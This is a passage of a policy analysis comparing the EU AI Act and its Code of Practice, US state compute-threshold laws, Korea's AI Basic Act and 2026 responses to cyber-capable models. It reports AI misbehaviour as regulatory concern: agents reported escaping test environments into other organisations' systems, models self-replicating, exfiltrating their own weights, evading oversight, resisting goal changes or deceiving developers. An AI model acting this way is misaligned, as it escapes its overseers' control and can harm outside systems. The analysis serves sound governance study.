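The Act gives examples of these risks in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons development, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". EU law therefore mentioned autonomous replication in June 2024, a month before NIST published a profile that omitted it. The recital also says that systemic risks increase with both "model capabilities and model reach", so it combines the arguments from breadth and from dangerous ability.

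### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is vague on its own. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show the Commission that it meets the same duties another way.

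The chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess for each model in the tier.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents, including making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Self-replication is one of the possible causes.
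- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

This fixed list resembles the ones in company policies, but a signatory must also look for other risks. It compiles candidates from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses. It then considers possible sources of each risk. The chapter's list of sources includes fourteen capabilities, among them planning far ahead, evading human oversight and automating AI research, and tendencies such as resisting changes to a model's goals. An analyst working from this list would be much more likely to think of dangerous capabilities than one working from ISO/IEC 42001's annex.

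The evaluations must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This resembles the open-ended red-teaming that Campos and colleagues recommended, though testers can still miss an ability they have no reason to suspect.

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

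The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak testing, future improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company's biology tier begins at a score of 60% on some test, and outsiders have got scores up to ten points higher than the company's own testers. With a sensible margin, the company would treat a score of 50% as having reached the tier.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which makes some delays depend on what competitors are doing.

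The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, however. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies choose the level themselves and have to fix their criteria in advance. But the Code also lets them update their frameworks, so CSET is a little too optimistic in saying that they can't adjust the level flexibly before a release. A company could still weaken a standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it would have to explain the change in a log and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

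The AI Office could also object that a company set its risk tolerance far too high, because the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Certifiers don't have this power under ISO/IEC 42001.

Signatories to the Code must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout its life at points they define by time, training computation, stage of development or similar measures. They must repeat the full assessment if there are reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has received further training, more tools or more computation for each answer, or because a similar model has been involved in a near miss. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

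ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for reassessment after significant changes, but unlike the Code, it doesn't specify that a new ability or a new tool counts as one. The Code's weak point is internal deployment, because it requires the full assessment before release but not before internal use. A developer could therefore use a new model inside the company for months after only the lighter tests, unless one of those tests gave it a reason to do more.

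The security rules also depend on capability. Each signatory must decide which attackers to defend against based on its models' current and expected capabilities, and the definition of insider threats includes models that try to copy out their own weights. If weights do leak, the signatory must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief could get the better model for free, but it could wrongly exempt a model that is worse overall and better at virology.

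### What came from standards and what came from companies

| Part of the Code | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| A cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risk | ISO 31000 |
| Risk as the probability and severity of harm | Guide 51 |
| Separate people for taking, monitoring and checking risks | Older safety-critical industries |
| Capability tiers, with safeguards planned for each | Company policies |
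| Uplift studies, red-teaming and protection of model weights | Company policies |
| An unredacted report to a regulator | Neither ISO standards nor company policies |

Under the Code's preferred arrangement (third row), the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) notes that these rules reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

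Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, found that the Code's second draft already required essentially the core elements of company policies. The draft also went beyond them, for instance by asking companies to describe the chain of events that could lead from a model to a disaster. The Code has since influenced guidance for companies in turn. METR (2025) based its template for company frameworks mainly on the Code and only secondarily on what existing company policies had in common.

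The Oxford-led comparison of October 2025 recommended combining the two traditions, which the Code had largely done three months earlier. The two are connected through Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison and was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

The Act and its Code of Practice fill some gaps in the companies' policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but as a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must define capability tiers for cyberattacks, which it can do in a separate document for the AI Office. The Code still doesn't require a separate tier for autonomous replication. It includes replication under loss of control, so a company could define its loss-of-control tiers by other abilities and mention replication only briefly.

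### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A software firm licenses it and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The model can also provide enough virology guidance to help a novice make a pathogen.

The hiring tool is a high-risk use, so the software firm must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and allow for human oversight. If the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, these checks should reveal the disparity. The developer must also give the firm documentation on the model's abilities and limits, which would have helped DSIT's fictional accountancy firm.

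None of these duties would lead anyone to discover what the model knows about virology. The firm has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it would naturally think of an employer who rejects everyone the tool ranks low without reading their applications. The tool might produce only a ranked list, in which case an applicant couldn't use it to ask about pathogens. The firm would have the same duties if it had built the tool on a model with no knowledge of biology.

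The systemic-risk rules apply to the developer and depend very little on the hiring tool. The developer must assess biological risk even if every customer is a recruitment firm, and needs stronger safeguards if the model reaches a higher tier. Signatories must also consider risks beyond the four specified ones, including discrimination, but discrimination counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Biased rankings usually aren't, because much weaker models produce them too.

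| Hazard | Rules for high-risk uses | Rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks women unfairly | Covered | Covered only if the risk is systemic |
| A novice gets help with a pathogen | Not covered | Covered |
| The model copies itself from the developer's servers | Not covered | Covered, but perhaps not before release |
| A specialised tool designs a dangerous virus | Not covered | Probably not covered |

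The last row shows a gap between the Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk uses. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", which a tool trained only on genetic sequences would probably lack. Designing viruses isn't on the list of high-risk uses either. The Act would therefore treat the tool as minimal risk, however dangerous it was, though other laws on pathogens would still apply to its users.

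### European standards and the delay

For high-risk systems, the details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. A company that follows these European standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give it that presumption. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards. Their drafts include one on AI risk management, prEN 18228.

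An existing ISO standard wouldn't have been enough, because the Act addresses harm to people, not an organisation's own objectives. The ISO standards for AI were also written mainly for narrow systems, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

The European drafts have much the same limitation. The Commission's request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, so the risk management standard would cover a high-risk product built on a general-purpose model, such as a hiring tool, but not the model itself. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on systemic risk, and developers can rely on the Code until those exist.

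The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The law postponing them was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of them would have started to apply (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The high-risk rules, which date from 2021, will therefore take effect more than two years after the rules negotiators added in 2023, which have applied to new models since August 2025.

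### Who has signed, and who enforces

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta hasn't signed. The list doesn't include leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act still applies to all of them if they offer their models in the EU.

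Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes dialogue with companies as the first tool of choice, and these powers as being for cases where dialogue isn't enough (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

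Britain lacks these powers. If the AI Office and a developer disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the AI Office could have it taken off the European market.

The AI Office may not have enough people to find out. In July a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. In an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several campaign groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about test results and how much computation they used.

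### The first test is about timing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked when models had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

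It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that lawyers see testing as outside the Act's reach because of an exemption for research, and they have a good textual argument. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Another article of the Act exempts research, testing and development before release more generally.

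There are also good arguments that the Act applies before release and to internal use. Developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which would be odd if the Act did not cover the model before release. The duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from development. Another recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even where a company uses a model only for its own internal processes. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that is already on sale.

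Signatories to the Code of Practice accept that they should manage risk during development, before a model reaches the market. But the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't apply to a test, the Commission probably can't fine a company for breaking the Code during that test.

The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since a model that escapes during testing can do as much damage as one that escapes afterwards. If the lawyers are right, though, the EU's framework names autonomous replication as a risk, but developers' duty to look for it and the penalties for ignoring it apply only after the period when it may be most likely to happen.

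### Does 10<sup>25</sup> pick out the right models?

Critics often say that the compute presumption catches the wrong models. Pistillo notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks. Its published size and training data imply that its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the threshold. Outside estimates for the original GPT-4 are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the threshold. The Act would therefore presume that GPT-4 was the dangerous model, although it was the weaker of the two and OpenAI's 2024 study found no significant effect on biological planning.

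The Commission can correct both mistakes. It can accept a rebuttal for a model like GPT-4, which happens before anyone has been harmed. It can also designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, but that depends on somebody noticing what the model can do, perhaps after its weights are free to download. The scientists responsible for alerting the Commission to such models were appointed only in June 2026, ten months after model providers' duties began.

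The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks to it by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. This is much quicker than amending the Act, but deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder than making the change.

A threshold meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability should fall over time. If training efficiency triples every year, as Anthropic assumes for illustration, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation after about two years, so the threshold would have to fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models use more computation, the threshold would have to rise to keep the tier limited to the few leading developers. Lowering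 it would bring in many small developers whose models are mostly harmless, which France, Germany and Italy wanted to avoid in 2023, while raising it would exempt models that can still help with a pathogen merely because newer models can do more.

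## Laws triggered by training compute

In the EU, passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can exempt a harmless model or add a dangerous one below the threshold. Three American states use a compute threshold as a fixed boundary. Their laws don't cover a model below it, whatever the model can do, so they depend much more than EU law on how well compute predicts which models are dangerous.

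### Why lawmakers use compute

A law about dangerous models has to tell developers in advance whether it applies to them. A law based on capability, the obvious choice, can't do this because nobody can test a model before it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) compares possible triggers by when people can measure them, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

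Compute meets these standards well. Developers estimate it before training because they have to budget for it. Fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips much more easily than access to algorithms.

Compute has also tracked capability reasonably well. For years the best way to get a better language model was to train a bigger one on more text, and the compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months.

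The outside check is still mostly theoretical. Ansari points out that the EU and the US relied on figures that companies reported, with no independent way to verify them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier New York AI rule let companies decide whether it applied to them, and there was little sign that they complied.

### Estimating the number

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

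training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it is trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

The sizes below are those of two Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10<sup>25</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
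|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 380% | 38% |

The larger model is well over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but far below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in American laws. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the higher threshold. Models are not known to change in any special way at either threshold.

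### The American instruments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. This was a sensible attempt to fit the threshold to a particular hazard, but none of the state laws copied it.

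The order also required reporting for very large computing clusters, under criteria that included a speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and three states have since passed laws of their own.

| Instrument | Compute trigger | Extra test for the main duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
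|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for mainly biological data | None | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Same | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Starts in January 2027 |
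| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Starts in January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

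New York's law was originally broader. According to JD Supra, the version signed in December 2025 covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. It also defined large developers by their compute spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

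An even earlier version, published by the New York State Senate, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act omits this ban, which was the only rule that could have blocked a release because of a model's capabilities.

Supporters of California's bill also narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

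### What SB 53 makes a company do

SB 53 uses compute and revenue only to determine which companies must comply. Their central duty, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights and manage their internal use of models.

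The hazards the law names include expert-level help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

But the company decides what goes in the framework. It could set its biology threshold at a model that designs and makes a new pathogen by itself, and do very little about a model that helps novices make pathogens. Critics would notice, but the law doesn't specify a stricter threshold.

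The main benefit is that companies are now legally bound by their promises. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to this rule, so the embarrassment probably matters more than the fine. Companies also have an incentive to promise less, since each promise is another they could break, and a vague framework may be the safest legally.

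A company can also change its promises, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. If it weakened a security standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, it could lawfully wait until 22 days after the release to explain the change.

SB 53 covers internal deployment better than the EU Code of Practice does. Large developers' frameworks must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. The developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These requirements apply even before a model's release, when the Code requires only lighter tests.

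The rules on incidents are weaker. In California, theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, when a warning is too late to give defenders most of its benefit. If a model copied itself to outside servers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The early New York text would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft or escape demonstrably increased the risk.

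The revenue test creates another gap. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train the most capable model in the world without needing a framework. When it released the model, it would have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. If it kept the model for internal research, it wouldn't have to publish even those.

Illinois's audits will help outsiders see whether companies keep their commitments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, requires them to have expertise in frontier safety, and forbids paying them based on the result. But they audit compliance with the act, which lets the company decide what its framework contains, so, like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, they could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework.

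### The first year in California

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement laws like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may occur before they act. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules by letting companies design their own practices and making them disclose what they find.

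Writing a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues call it a "critical first step" but think California still needs stronger evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates its own development. They also treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

Some of the contributors have a stake in the answer. Singer helped write the California report that first proposed "trust but verify", and two other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but they were unlikely to conclude that the approach was a mistake.

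The argument for gathering evidence is still good, because a government that doesn't know what models can do is badly placed to set limits. But SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. State officials receive companies' reports and whistleblowers' tips, and they can seek penalties for misleading statements. The law doesn't give them the power to test a model, which the EU's AI Office has.

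### Korea's two lists

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates some systems based on their use and others based on their training compute. The regulated uses include student assessment and decisions about public services, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Providers of such "high-impact" systems must, for example, arrange for human oversight and keep records of their safety measures.

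A second category, "high-performance" AI, starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems may have to run a risk management plan over the system's whole life. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can belong to both categories. (It gives the threshold as operations per second, but the threshold is a total.)

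Korea's structure is much like the EU's, but its training-compute threshold is ten times higher. An exam-marking tool built on Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would count as high-impact in Korea because of how schools use it, but the model was trained with too little compute to count as high-performance. Like the EU's rules for hiring tools, the duties for high-impact systems would be unlikely to reveal any knowledge the model has of pathogens.

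Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier, though it is a state law, and the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

### Where compute and danger come apart

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that more efficient algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Illinois's framework duty begins 27 months after California's governor signed SB 53. At Epoch's central rate, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the signing will by then take about 10<sup>25</sup>. Across the plausible range, it will take between a quarter and a fortieth of the original computation.

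DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model, but training it took only about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the threshold would miss DeepSeek's then-latest models, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards make a given ability more dangerous, and training compute doesn't measure how strong a model's safeguards are.

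After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because this later training has become more important. The three state laws avoid the simplest version of this mistake by including reinforcement learning in the compute total.

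They can't fix the underlying problem, which is that a little of this training can change a model a lot. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning raised a version of V3 from 15.6% to 71% on a competition mathematics test. It later said that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000, which added only about a twentieth to the reported cost of training V3. These gains were in mathematics, and virology may differ, but there's no obvious reason why dangerous skills should improve only with expensive training.

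DeepSeek also used distillation, training a 32-billion-parameter model from another company on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The smaller model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%. Even if every example were 10,000 tokens long, training on them once would take about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than 1/60,000 of the American threshold.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to the same model. It doesn't mention compute used for a different model whose outputs the developer trained its own model on, a practice called distillation. New York's original act had a clause that covered distillation directly, and its removal is one of the more serious changes in the amendment.

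**Computation at the time of use.** A model can also do better by reasoning for longer or trying many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10<sup>24</sup> if it can use more computation while running. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the effect could be large.

The compute thresholds in these laws do not count the compute used to run a model repeatedly on a task, which can make a rare success likely. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so 300 attempts of 10,000 tokens each with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train it.

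Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run the attack and see whether it works, but someone with 300 different protocols for making a virus would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find the good one. So this weakness of compute thresholds is probably worse for cyberattacks than for biology.

**Small biology models.** The original Evo, the DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion DNA letters. The formula gives roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, below even the executive order's special threshold for biological data. Its successor, Evo 2, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about 20 times the order's biological threshold and a fiftieth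 of the states' threshold.

Training such a model with more compute wouldn't necessarily bring it under the state laws either, because they cover only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, whether or not they are foundation models, would address this hazard much better, though it would also cover plenty of harmless research.

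### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think the thresholds measure risk. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easily applied initial filter for finding developers who deserve closer attention. Ansari similarly calls the thresholds a useful pre-screen.

This is a strong defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If crossing the threshold first requires a developer to run some tests, the developer of a harmless model spends some time and money on them, and the results can then show that the model needs no special safeguards. This is a small burden for a company that has just paid for 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

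It is a much weaker defence against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody has to test the models that the filter misses. The law therefore needs another way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate models, but the three state laws have no equivalent. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust who the law covers.

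California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting to legislate, like NIST's rule against speculative risks, is reasonable only if the danger grows slowly.

### Other possible triggers

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to test for the dangerous ability. This would catch an efficient model, a distilled one or a small biology model, if someone ran the test. But a model can be tested only after at least some training, and Bommasani and colleagues ask which tests are reliable enough to use in law. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have an incentive to run weak tests.

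For audits, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with progress automatically but, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, it stops covering a dangerous model once better ones arrive. They acknowledge that it also misses specialised models with dangerous skills, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Such a combination seems better than any single number. A compute threshold could determine who must test, and the results, along with evidence from outsiders about models below the threshold, could determine who needs stronger safeguards.

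Entity-based regulation regulates developers rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because the risks depend on everything a company does, including with models it never releases. It would also make the amount of compute used in any single training run much less important. A Michigan bill with no compute threshold would have covered companies that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

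Bommasani and colleagues warn that laws triggered by ordinary measures of company size, such as headcount, can miss small but important AI developers and cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI development is a better measure than revenue because it would include a well-funded company with no product. It would still miss someone who cheaply distilled a dangerous model, so it works better for regulating a leading developer's conduct than for finding every dangerous model.

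**Perplexity.** The newest proposal comes from OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

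perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the trained model rather than the resources used to train it. A more efficient algorithm that predicts text better would lower perplexity even if it used very little compute. Scores on knowledge tests also jumped after prediction error fell, which suggests that some abilities depend on how well a model predicts text.

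Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is especially damaging because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore keep improving its model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

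Perplexity is also an average, so it is a poor measure of a specialised hazard. If one word in 100,000 of the test text concerned virology, and a model's perplexity on those words fell from 100 to 5, its overall perplexity would fall by about 0.003%. A limit based on overall perplexity might slow general progress, but a model could become an expert on viruses with almost no change in the measure.

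## Cyber-capable models in 2026

A model can gain a specialised skill, such as virology or hacking, while its overall scores barely change. In 2026 hacking became the first such skill to force companies and governments to act. Models could now find large numbers of serious flaws in widely used software. Knowing about a flaw lets defenders repair it, but it also lets attackers break in. The models' intended uses had hardly changed, so the year tested which rules lead people to notice a dangerous ability and which lead them to act on it.

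### Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers had equally capable models. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, and Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

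Willison describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Anthropic treated the two differently because of what Mythos Preview could do. A framework that looked only at intended use would have given no reason to sell one and withhold the other, because their stated purpose, customers and setting would have been much the same.

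Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision was a judgement that none of the policy's written triggers required. It looks like a good one, but it doesn't bind Anthropic next time, and another company with the same test results could have released its model without breaking any promise. Anthropic did at least publish its evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

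Glasswing was an attempt to use the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before attackers get the same ability. AISI estimates that openly available models lag by four to eight months. If that held for hacking, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have become free to download between early August and early December 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the buffer a "defender's window" and says the defenders' advantage may be temporary.

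### The executive order

The federal government's first formal response to the Mythos announcement came eight weeks later, on 2 June, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on its cyber capability. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model had to be to qualify.

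Developers of covered models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of outside defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the clearinghouse should help operators of critical infrastructure if the information arrives in time, but a federal store of sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers.

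The trigger covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology, however much the model helped a novice make a pathogen. The early access is also timed to release, so it does little about models that developers already use internally, although developers can ask about models still under development.

The order also does not require developers to do anything. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though a leading US developer needed a licence ten days after President Trump signed it.

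### The export controls of 12 June

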